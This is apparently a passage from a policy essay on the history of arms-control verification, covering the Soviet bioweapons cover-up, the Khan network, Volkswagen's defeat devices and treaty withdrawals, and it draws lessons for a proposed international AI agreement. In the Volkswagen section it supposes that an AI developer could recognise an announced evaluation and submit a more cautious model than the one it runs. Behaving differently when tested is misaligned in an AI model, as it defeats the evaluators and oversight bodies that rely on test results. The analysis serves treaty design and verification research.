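The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and within a year was expanding its weapons work through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be civilian. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* says Biopreparat employed 50,000 people in 52 facilities. That is a magazine's figure, not an official count, but nobody now disputes that the programme was very large.

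Other members of the convention could rely only on their own intelligence services, and in 1979 they received an unusually strong hint. Anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In October a West German newspaper run by Soviet émigrés reported the outbreak, and in 1980 the United States claimed that a military laboratory had caused it. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, which was plausible because natural anthrax does spread this way. Some American allies and independent experts thought the American evidence was thin, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

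The argument lasted through the 1980s because no foreign inspector had the right to visit the site. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that local pathologists had quietly saved autopsy samples, which disproved the story about meat when international experts were finally able to examine them. Russian and American researchers also spent two years interviewing survivors and studying health records, and traced the spores to a military facility. But a leak from a laboratory would not by itself have proved that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, which allows members to keep small quantities of dangerous organisms for defensive research. Its accusers also needed to know the scale and purpose of the work.

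Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatjan Alibekov, senior scientists who had run the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected and described it. The Soviet leadership still did not give way at once. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up while Britain and the United States protested. By then, both governments were fairly sure of the violation but still could not end it.

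Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russian state, acknowledged the outbreak's military origin in 1992, thirteen years after it happened and nearly twenty after the expansion began. He had been the Communist Party's chief official in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In April 1992 he ordered an end to offensive research, but a 2012 history quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* concludes that his officials did not obey. The Iraqi discovery had led governments to strengthen an existing inspection system, but the convention had no such system and still has no inspectors.

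### The Khan network's customers

Iraq had bought abroad much of the equipment for its centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Davis and Kay describe how easily it obtained special steel and machine tools from Western suppliers despite export controls. Some manufacturers may not have known where their goods were going, but the middlemen did. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, turned this kind of covert procurement into a business.

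Khan's three customers were Libya, Iran and North Korea. Libya and Iran were members of the NPT, while Pakistan had never joined. The network thus used knowledge from a country outside the treaty to help members violate it secretly. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for which Khan had to make or buy about a million parts. He also supplied uranium gas and a weapon design. A factory in Malaysia machined many of the parts and sent them through Dubai. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that a South African branch built a system to operate 1,000 centrifuges.

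Export controls are national, so an official in any one country saw at most one stage of this trade. ElBaradei said that one country might design a component, a second manufacture it, a third ship it and a fourth assemble it for use in a fifth (Dawn, *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*). Few of those stages look suspicious on their own. In early 2004 it was unclear whether the Malaysian factory knew it was making centrifuge parts, and the shipping company said the container was labelled "building materials" (Los Angeles Times, 2004). IAEA inspectors in Libya had no more chance of noticing the project than they had had of noticing Iraq's, because Libya did not declare it.

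In October 2003, American and Italian authorities took the parts off a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, in the Italian port of Taranto. A commentary in The Washington Times (2007) describes the search as part of a continuing programme of checks on ships. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*, a summary of a talk by the former weapons inspector David Albright, attributes it to the CIA, which had penetrated the Malaysian company. Albright's account is more convincing, because inspectors making a routine check would have had little reason to single out a container of building materials. This was the fourth shipment from the factory, so the first three had apparently got through.

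Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December. It had begun talks with the United States and Britain about giving up its weapons before the seizure, so the seizure may only have hastened the decision, though many accounts present it as the cause. Pakistan removed Khan from his position early in 2004, after American officials confronted its president with the evidence.

The network had by then been trading since the 1980s, and American intelligence had partly penetrated it by 2000. Governments that watch a smuggling ring for three years may learn who its customers are, but the goods keep moving while they watch. An AI regime's breakout time therefore has to cover any period in which an intelligence agency knows about a violation and chooses to wait. The arrests also came too late to recover everything. According to Dawn, an IAEA report on Libya found that the network had passed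 on much of its information in electronic form, so copies might have reached any number of buyers. Governments could seize the machines, but they could not be sure they had found every copy of the designs.

### Volkswagen and the test it recognised

Of these cases, Volkswagen's diesel scandal most closely resembles a company passing an AI safety evaluation dishonestly. No car may be sold in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, the manufacturer must submit the results of a standard emissions test and describe every device that changes how the pollution controls work, so Volkswagen's certificates depended largely on its own declarations. The law forbids defeat devices, which weaken the pollution controls in normal driving without a permitted reason.

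According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017), Volkswagen engineers realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions test. In the test, a car is driven on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern. Software in the car recognised the pattern and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, it weakened them, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. IAV, a Berlin engineering firm, helped to write the code and admitted in its own plea agreement with the department that the engineers' names for the software included "cycle beating" and the "acoustic function".

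The official results were accurate, but the cars kept their emissions low only during official tests, so regulators could have repeated the laboratory test many times without finding the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research group, wanted to know how diesels performed on real roads. It paid West Virginia University $69,387, about a third of what the researchers had first proposed, to drive three cars carrying portable measuring equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results. One of the two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The researchers had not set out to catch anyone, and one of them, Thiruvengadam (2019), wrote in a slide presentation that "serendipity played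 a major role".

ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 diesel cars, most of them supplied by members of a European working group that was already preparing to add road tests to the rules. High emissions on the road did not by themselves prove fraud, because an engine may pollute more on a steep hill than in a laboratory for ordinary mechanical reasons. Volkswagen exploited this ambiguity for about a year and a half by giving regulators technical explanations it knew were false. It also issued a software update that supposedly improved the cars but in fact made them better at recognising the test, partly by monitoring the steering wheel's angle.

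Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The admission was incomplete. The first official notice covered roughly 482,000 cars with smaller engines. In November the EPA accused the company of cheating on some larger diesels too, and Volkswagen then conceded that every larger diesel model it had sold in America since 2009 had a defeat device. The final total was about 590,000 cars. The cheating lasted about nine years from design to admission, and the cars were on sale for about seven of those years.

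The criminal and civil penalties and two earlier settlements over the cars and their pollution came to about $20 billion, or $34,000 per car. Suppose Volkswagen expected to gain $2 billion from the scheme (an invented figure). By the cheating condition, the fraud was then worth attempting only if the chance of detection was below 2/22, or about 9%. Either the managers believed they were very unlikely to be caught, or they did not know how large the penalty would be. An AI regime could guard against the second possibility by announcing its penalties in advance.

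A week after its first notice, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The settlement also required Volkswagen to run road tests with the type of equipment that had revealed the violations. The equivalent for AI would be to measure systems in ordinary use as well as in announced evaluations, because a developer that knows the test might submit a more cautious version of its model than the one it runs. But anyone can buy or borrow a car, whereas a developer may keep its most capable model inside the company. Outsiders could then repeat the West Virginia experiment only if the regime gave them access.

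### Where the checks stopped

In Iraq and at Volkswagen, the overseers competently examined what the violator had chosen to show them. These checks had some effect. Baker finds no case in about fifty years in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under IAEA safeguards. The states that cheated built secret facilities instead, which costs more because a secret programme cannot use the declared plants and needs its own supplies.

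If overseers would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 10% at undeclared ones, and hiding a site costs nothing extra, a cheat will choose an undeclared site. The chance of being caught, p, is then 10%. In the earlier example, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 30, cheating is worthwhile whenever p is below 25%, so this regime would not deter anyone. Raising the detection rate at undeclared sites to 30% would be enough to deter cheating, but raising the rate at declared sites to 99% would make no difference. If the hidden site costs an extra 6 units, the cheat expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 − 6 = 0, and a 10% chance of detection is just enough. Checks on declared sites can therefore help to deter secret violations, but only by forcing cheats to use hidden sites, and only if those sites are expensive.

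Negotiators of the early nuclear safeguards knew that they were leaving out undeclared sites. Baker collects experts' explanations for this, while noting that they usually cite little evidence. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought that most countries could not master the technology on their own. They also believed that governments would reject wider access and that inspectors had no good way to search anyway. Some of this was true at the time. The mistake was to write agreements that were hard to change when it stopped being true, so the repair that began after 1991 still needed each state's consent. Drafters of an AI treaty may be tempted by similar assumptions, for example that only a few companies can train a powerful model.

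Routine checks exposed none of the four violations. Insiders contributed to most of the discoveries, but many spoke late. Iraq employed 27,000 people on its programme, and the engineer who helped explain it fled only after the war. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat was larger and lasted longer. A big workforce therefore does not guarantee an early leak, at least in a dictatorship that can punish informers and their families. Outside measurement worked when something physical left the violator's control, such as anthrax spores, a container of machine parts or a car.

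The violators also confessed in stages. Iraq revised its declaration repeatedly, the Soviet Union admitted the deaths but lied about their cause, and Volkswagen first admitted cheating only on its smaller engines. Overseers who find one hidden data centre should probably not accept the owner's first account of how many it has hidden.

### How much a clean record proves

Baker's review of nuclear verification is more encouraging than these cases. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the limits that Washington and Moscow placed on their own arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has "zero known major failures". For the NPT, that system is the original safeguards together with the Additional Protocol. The failures occurred under weaker, earlier systems. The original safeguards alone missed secret facilities in Iraq,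 Libya, Iran and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Even so, no country has acquired a nuclear weapon while a member of the NPT.

The clean record rests on very few tests. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying it. Inspectors did detect undeclared activity there. Under the treaties between Washington and Moscow that had extensive inspections, Baker counts one allegation of serious secret cheating, which the United States made about a Russian missile. A system that catches only half of all violators would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one attempt and a 25% chance after two. The IAEA itself is cautious about ruling out undeclared activity, and for 2021 it had not finished that evaluation for 60 of the 132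 states that had accepted both agreements.

The record also leaves out undiscovered violations. If only inspectors could find violations, even inspectors who missed every one would have no known failures. The record is informative only because missed violations can come to light in other ways, as Iraq's did through a war. Suppose that each programme the stronger safeguards missed had an independent one-in-two chance of being exposed by now, through defectors, rival intelligence agencies or changes of government. If the inspectors had missed four programmes, the chance that all four were still secret would be 1 in 16. If they had missed one, it would be 1 in 2. The lack of any such exposure is therefore fairly good evidence against many hidden programmes, but weak evidence against one.

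The four cases in this section have the reverse problem, since they are famous because the violations were large and were discovered. They took about nine to twenty years to come fully to light, but that range is not a reliable guide to the typical delay. Small violations that inspectors notice within weeks rarely become famous, so looking only at famous cases makes the typical delay seem longer. Leaving out violations that are still hidden has the opposite effect. The cases are better evidence of how cheating can work than of how often it succeeds.

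Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain undiscovered. States want nuclear weapons largely for deterrence and prestige, which both require others to know about the weapons. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors hid, as happened in South Africa and Brazil. The first reason is strong for finished weapons, although Israel and South Africa, two of the ten states that have acquired them, were slow to announce that they had. It is weaker for failed programmes, which a government may prefer to forget, and weaker still for a secret AI model, which could be useful without anyone else knowing.

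## States that stayed outside treaties or left them

Catching every secret violation of the NPT would not have stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. India, Pakistan and South Africa built theirs while outside the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Israel, which probably had a bomb by the time the treaty opened for signature in 1968, has never joined.

### India's 34 years outside

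The NPT permits nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had tested one before 1967. India refused to sign, objecting that the treaty made this division permanent. It had already bought a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, promising both sellers that it would use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and in May 1974 exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, calling the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Because India had not signed the NPT, the test did not violate it, and Canada and the United States could object only about the terms of sale.

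The exporting countries responded by changing those terms together. Seven of them began meeting in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports. France took part, although it did not join the NPT until 1992. At first, a buyer had to accept inspection only of what it bought. From 1992, the group generally refused to supply any country other than the five recognised nuclear powers unless it opened all its nuclear plants to inspectors, which India would not do.

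The restrictions hurt India's nuclear power stations, which by 2008 were running far below capacity for lack of uranium, but they did not persuade India to disarm. India tested five more nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan conducted its first tests later that month.

The United States then sought India as a partner, partly to balance China. Under a deal that George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh outlined in 2005, India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing. In September 2008 the 45 members of the suppliers' group exempted India from their rule by consensus. India could now buy reactors and fuel like a member of the NPT, while keeping its weapons and eight uninspected reactors. In 2015 it signed a contract to buy uranium from Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made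 the plutonium for the 1974 test.

Supporters of the exemption pointed out that it brought more reactors under inspection and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not been the base for a smuggling network. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and that countries which had given up nuclear weapons in return for nuclear trade would see India get the trade while keeping its weapons. Both arguments have merit. Few countries could copy India, which waited 34 years and had a huge market and a strategic position to offer. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. But the countries best able to wait are also the ones whose absence most harms a treaty.

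Israel has neither openly tested a nuclear weapon nor admitted to having one, and American support has protected it from most of the penalties that India faced. The penalties for staying outside a treaty evidently depend a good deal on which states support the outsider.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, when it was hoping to get power reactors from the Soviet Union, but it did not bring an inspection agreement into force until 1992. In the meantime, it started up a small reactor at Yongbyon and built a plant for extracting plutonium. When inspectors arrived, North Korea declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples indicated several. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, a power it had never used in Iraq. Scher and colleagues cite this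 as a case in which members' intelligence prompted the agency to act.

North Korea replied in March with a notice of withdrawal. The NPT lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe those events, but no one else has to agree that they are serious enough. The treaty has no provision on returning equipment or material. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice one day before it would have taken effect.

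A 1994 agreement froze the Yongbyon reactor and left about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, where inspectors could watch them. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a different type. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, saying it had used up all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. The other members have never settled whether the withdrawal was lawful. North Korea extracted the plutonium from the rods, enough for perhaps five or six bombs, and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

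North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years and nine months after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. That interval overstates how long other states had to respond, because North Korea had already done the slow part of the work, building the reactor and irradiating the fuel, while it was a member. By 2003, the only remaining protection for the fuel rods was a set of seals and cameras that it could remove in a day. American intelligence agencies thought it might have made one or two bombs from plutonium extracted before 1992. If they were right, North Korea is an exception to the NPT's record of no member ever acquiring a weapon.

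Treaty membership mainly gave North Korea time, because for six years other governments treated it as a member while nobody inspected the plant that mattered. People often say that North Korea left with technology it had gained through membership, but this is only partly true. The reactor was its own, based on an old British design, and its centrifuge technology came from the Khan network.

A member that builds a large enrichment plant openly, under inspection, would be in a stronger position than North Korea was, because it could leave on three months' notice with the plant in working order. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to insist on a right to reclaim what they had sold if the buyer withdrew. That right would not cover plants a country had built itself.

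### Reasons for leaving

A departing government usually gives its reasons in the terms the exit clause requires, so its statement is weak evidence of why it left. The causes also overlap, but they may need different remedies.

The changed threat from Russia is the clearest explanation for the latest departures. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russian territory, and Russia, which never joined the convention, had used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Better verification among members could not have kept the five in the convention, because the threat came from a state outside it.

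The United States left the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, in August 2019. Its official reason was that Russia had violated the treaty. It had publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The accusation was probably sincere, since NATO allies endorsed it. But the United States had a second motive, because China had never been a party to the treaty and had built many missiles of the banned type. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) notes that some strategists had come to regard the INF Treaty, and an earlier treaty limiting missile defences, as too constraining.

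Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, because of the cost of complying. A Liberal government had ratified it in 2002 and accepted a target of 6% below 1990 emissions. By 2011 emissions were well above the 1990 level. A Conservative government, which had never liked the target, estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and it gave notice of withdrawal that December. The government also complained that the protocol placed no limits on the two largest emitters, since the United States had never ratified it and China had no target.

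A change of government therefore also contributed to Canada's exit, as it did to the American exit from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In Japan the change was slower. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 held its battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of Britain's or America's, and many of its naval officers considered this an insult. During the early 1930s they prevailed over colleagues who had supported the limits, while nationalist violence weakened the civilian politicians. Japan gave notice of withdrawal at the end of 1934. No new threat or treaty violation by the other powers explains the decision. A treaty that satisfies one government may last only as long as that government or its allies stay in power.

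Russia's conduct over New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had more to do with leverage. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) reports Russia's explanation that arms control could not be separated from the war in Ukraine, and describes the suspension as part of a wider effort to limit Western help for Kyiv.

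### How much warning the others had

Japan gave other countries the longest warning before leaving. The 1922 treaty required two years' notice, so Japan remained bound until the end of 1936. In November 1937, Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which was about twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The ship entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. Britain, France and the United States had time to sign a new treaty in 1936 that let them raise their limits if a country outside it built larger ships. They still underestimated *Yamato* because Japan concealed the size of its guns.

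Japan had also prepared to exceed the limits while they still applied. It built cruisers with six-inch gun mountings that it later replaced with eight-inch ones, and it designed some auxiliary ships for quick conversion into aircraft carriers. Neither step required a secret shipyard, because a ship could comply with the treaty when an observer saw it and still shorten the time Japan would need to expand its forces after leaving.

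The American exit from the INF Treaty shows that a notice period can give little protection when the forbidden item is nearly ready. The United States gave the required six months' notice and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. It was able to do so because it already had a similar missile on its ships, which the treaty did not cover, and had begun research that the treaty permitted. Russia had years of warning, since the United States had publicly accused it of developing a banned missile. If that accusation was correct, Russia had used its own membership as cover for the work.

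The five countries leaving the landmine convention also gave six months' notice, but several were much further from having the weapon. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines as members, so they had to buy new ones or start producing them again. Destroying the mines had lengthened their breakout time, which a notice period could not do.

Canada gave a full year's notice before leaving the Kyoto Protocol, and its exit took effect about two weeks before the end of the period in which it had to meet its emissions target. Compliance would have been judged only after that period, so Canada escaped the penalty for missing the target. Nobody could have used the notice year to prevent a violation, because the emissions had already happened.

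Russia stopped taking part in New START without using the withdrawal clause, and gave the United States no notice period. It continued to observe the warhead limits, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre. But it stopped sharing evidence through the treaty's on-site inspections, continuous data exchanges, and notifications of missile tests and weapons movements (Tufts Now, 2026). The United States then had to use its own satellites and spies to judge whether Russia was keeping its promise to observe the limits. The treaty remained in force for three more years as what the Atlantic Council (2026) calls a "hollow shell", and expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. Trump said he would seek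 a broader arrangement that included China.

In 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the landmine convention during its war with Russia. The convention has no suspension clause, and under its terms a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. Suspension lets a government escape a duty it dislikes without waiting out a notice period.

### What the MIRI draft does about leavers and outsiders

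The MIRI draft agreement, which would ban large AI training runs, has clauses that address most of these problems. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would direct the agreement, and a technical body would carry it out.

| Earlier problem | Provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| India regained nuclear trade without joining the NPT | Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders |
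| North Korea kept its reactor and fuel when it left | A departing state gives 12 months' notice and gives up its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or makes them permanently unusable |
| Members can build up capacity lawfully and then leave | The Council must approve sales of chipmaking equipment even between members, and may cap the number of chips produced each year |
| Russia stopped inspections without leaving New START | Members switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot verify |
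| New START reached its expiry date | The agreement has no end date |
| The United States and Russia argued for years about one missile | An accused member must explain itself within five days, and may face a challenge inspection |
| North Korea tested a bomb after leaving | Former members still face sanctions, sabotage or military action if they pursue superintelligence |

The treaty banning chemical weapons requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal and the one governing outer space requires a year, but Scher and colleagues found little precedent for the draft's demand that a departing state surrender what it owns. There is good reason for the demand, because at the speed given earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, in a little over three weeks. Twelve months' notice would be useless if the chips stayed in place. However,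 the draft sets no timetable for removing them within the year, so a departing state could promise to do it in the last month.

A government that wants to leave in order to build forbidden AI will also want to keep its chips, so it will probably ignore the clause, much as North Korea ignored the spirit of its notice period. The clause would then be useful mainly because a refusal to give up the chips would show what the government intended. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea, and they describe stronger options that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could each install switches that could permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

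Each of these options makes leaving harder but also makes joining riskier. A country that must hand over its chips when it leaves gets little of the protection that an exit clause normally provides. The draft seems to accept this drawback because it is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, including countries that regret having joined.

The provision for disputes is probably the weakest. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of itself. This would recreate the INF dispute, this time between the two countries that matter most. Each could still use its own intelligence agencies and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls protective action, which ranges from cyberattacks to the destruction of AI hardware. But a government that suspects its rival would prefer to have an option stronger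 than a written complaint and less drastic than an attack.

Outsiders would face export controls, closer surveillance and the same threat of force. They would also have a reason to join, since the draft allows members to keep and make AI chips under supervision. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and is claimed by China, might follow the rules without formally joining. Scher and colleagues point out that it already does this with nuclear power. It is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

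India is a harder precedent for the draft, which creates only a presumption against sales to outsiders. The technical body could allow an exception unless Washington or Beijing vetoed it. Any member of the suppliers' group could have blocked India's exemption, because the group decided by consensus, but it gave way under American pressure. A two-country veto might hold better when the outsider is friendly with one of the two countries and a rival of the other. Force would be a poor substitute for restricting sales. The draft relies on a right to act in self-defence before superintelligence exists, but many international lawyers reject such a right unless an attack is imminent. An outsider would not have agreed to the clause in which members promise not to treat these actions as aggression. If it had nuclear weapons, as India does, the members might not dare to act.

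### A sprint after collapse

Even a well-written exit clause cannot settle what happens if the whole agreement fails. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* scenario, the United States and China slow progress in algorithms but let the world keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that this would leave far more computing capacity available for rapid AI development if the deal broke down. The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software and each advance speeds up the next.

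In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, so an explosion starting in 2033 would be about 25 times as fast as one starting in 2030, and one starting in 2040 about 600 times as fast. A process taking a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040. A defector could also adopt every published algorithm deemed too dangerous to use under the deal. Each side would know this, and might race first because it feared the other was about to.

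How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without a deal. Forethought observes that if an uncontrolled explosion was already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, the extra data centres could create a new danger. The factor of five is also a guess about a process nobody has observed, and the estimate for 2040 multiplies it by itself four times.

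The scenario's solution is to make the data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country's data centres were within the other's reach. Chips would work only while the rival kept sending them encrypted permission. If the deal collapsed, both sides would be left with smaller stocks of chips in roughly their old proportions. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that a country unable to defend its data centres would destroy them itself as it withdrew, so the rival would not need to bomb them.

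Forethought doubts that the victim of a violation would carry out its threat to retaliate. If the United States cheated in 2040, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then lose its own, and its compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, or the United States could quickly rebuild. If Chinese leaders hesitated for a few days, they might be too late. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, but the treaty exists because people do not yet trust AI, and this would mean trusting it with a decision to bomb another country's property.

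Its main proposal is to cap compute instead of algorithms. Countries would stop building data centres and chip factories, and developers would make AI more capable slowly, through better software. If such a deal collapsed in 2033, a defector would have about as many chips as in 2030, and an intelligence explosion would not get the 25-fold speedup that came from extra hardware. But the defector would have better software than in 2030, so the collapse would not simply return the world to where it was then.

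*Five counterintuitive insights* gives two arguments against this proposal. New algorithms would reach hidden projects more easily than new chips would, and extra compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. Forethought accepts both points and is unsure which plan is safer overall. It prefers to start with the cap on compute because countries could lift it later but would be very reluctant to demolish data centres they had already built.

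That last argument is persuasive, though governments have sometimes destroyed expensive weapons. The 1922 naval treaty obliged its members to scrap dozens of large warships. But warships cost money to keep, while data centres make money and have owners who would lobby to save them.

How much this matters depends on how likely a collapse is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) treats collapse as the biggest danger of going too slowly, citing New START and the Iran deal, and concludes that countries should finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two. *Five counterintuitive insights* reports a colleague's subjective estimate that a slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 7% a year, and more than three-fifths of the ten-year risk would fall after the third year,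 when the scenario's stock of compute has already grown a hundredfold.

The MIRI draft would leave a defector fewer resources for a sprint, because it restricts algorithms as well as hardware and allows a cap on chip production, but it would let countries keep the chips they have. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if members dismantled those chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a shorter breakout time so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on inspectors and the threat of force to compensate.

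## What happened after violations were found

In 1961, Washington and Moscow were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret explosion. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate was neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. In *After Detection – What?*, Iklé (1961) argued that even very reliable detection would not deter a government that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In terms of the cheating condition, p < G/(G + L), he was asking how large L, the loss from being caught, would really be.

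*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains why Iklé expected L to be small. The country that a violation injures may have long-term policies that matter more to it than punishing a past violation. People around the world forget violations quickly, and sanctions impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones. The victim could restore the military balance by building whatever the treaty had forbidden, but a cheat that expects only this response has little to fear, because it will end up no worse off than without a treaty. Restoration alone therefore makes L zero and raises the threshold G/(G + L) to 100%, so cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. To deter cheating, the response has to go further, and Iklé warned that this would also burden the punisher with military spending and the risk of a new arms race.

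Roberts adds two difficulties that grew as treaties gained members. A violation may threaten only a few members, and he observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Governments may also find it more convenient to dispute an accuser's evidence than to help punish the violator. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that once a treaty is in force, officials tend to turn their attention elsewhere and hope somebody else will deal with any trouble.

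### Iran and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, which it had not declared to the IAEA. Inspectors who visited the following February found about 160 centrifuges, based on designs from the Khan network. The agency's board took three more years to report Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Iran continued to expand its enrichment program after the sanctions. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another secret plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, and by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

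Sanctions did not do serious damage until 2012, when Europe stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In July 2015 Iran and six powers agreed a deal under which Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and cut its stock of enriched uranium from around ten tonnes to 300 kilograms. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, which is enough for power stations but far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. American officials estimated that these limits increased the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could watch uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, which made it harder to supply a secret plant, and Iran could delay a visit to a suspect site by at most 24 days.

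The deal also included a procedure that diplomats called snapback. If one of the powers complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

The United States abandoned the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Donald Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran observed the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it ended the additional inspections and began enriching to 60%. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, almost all the other members of the Security Council said it had lost the right by leaving. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most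 Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, correctly says that the NPT obliges Iran to accept inspections regardless of the deal, but the ordinary inspections Iran continued to accept were weakest at undeclared sites.

Inspectors had meanwhile found traces of uranium at several such sites. Western officials suspect the traces come from a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran denies ever seeking a weapon, but it never explained the traces to the IAEA's satisfaction, and the agency's board found it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later.

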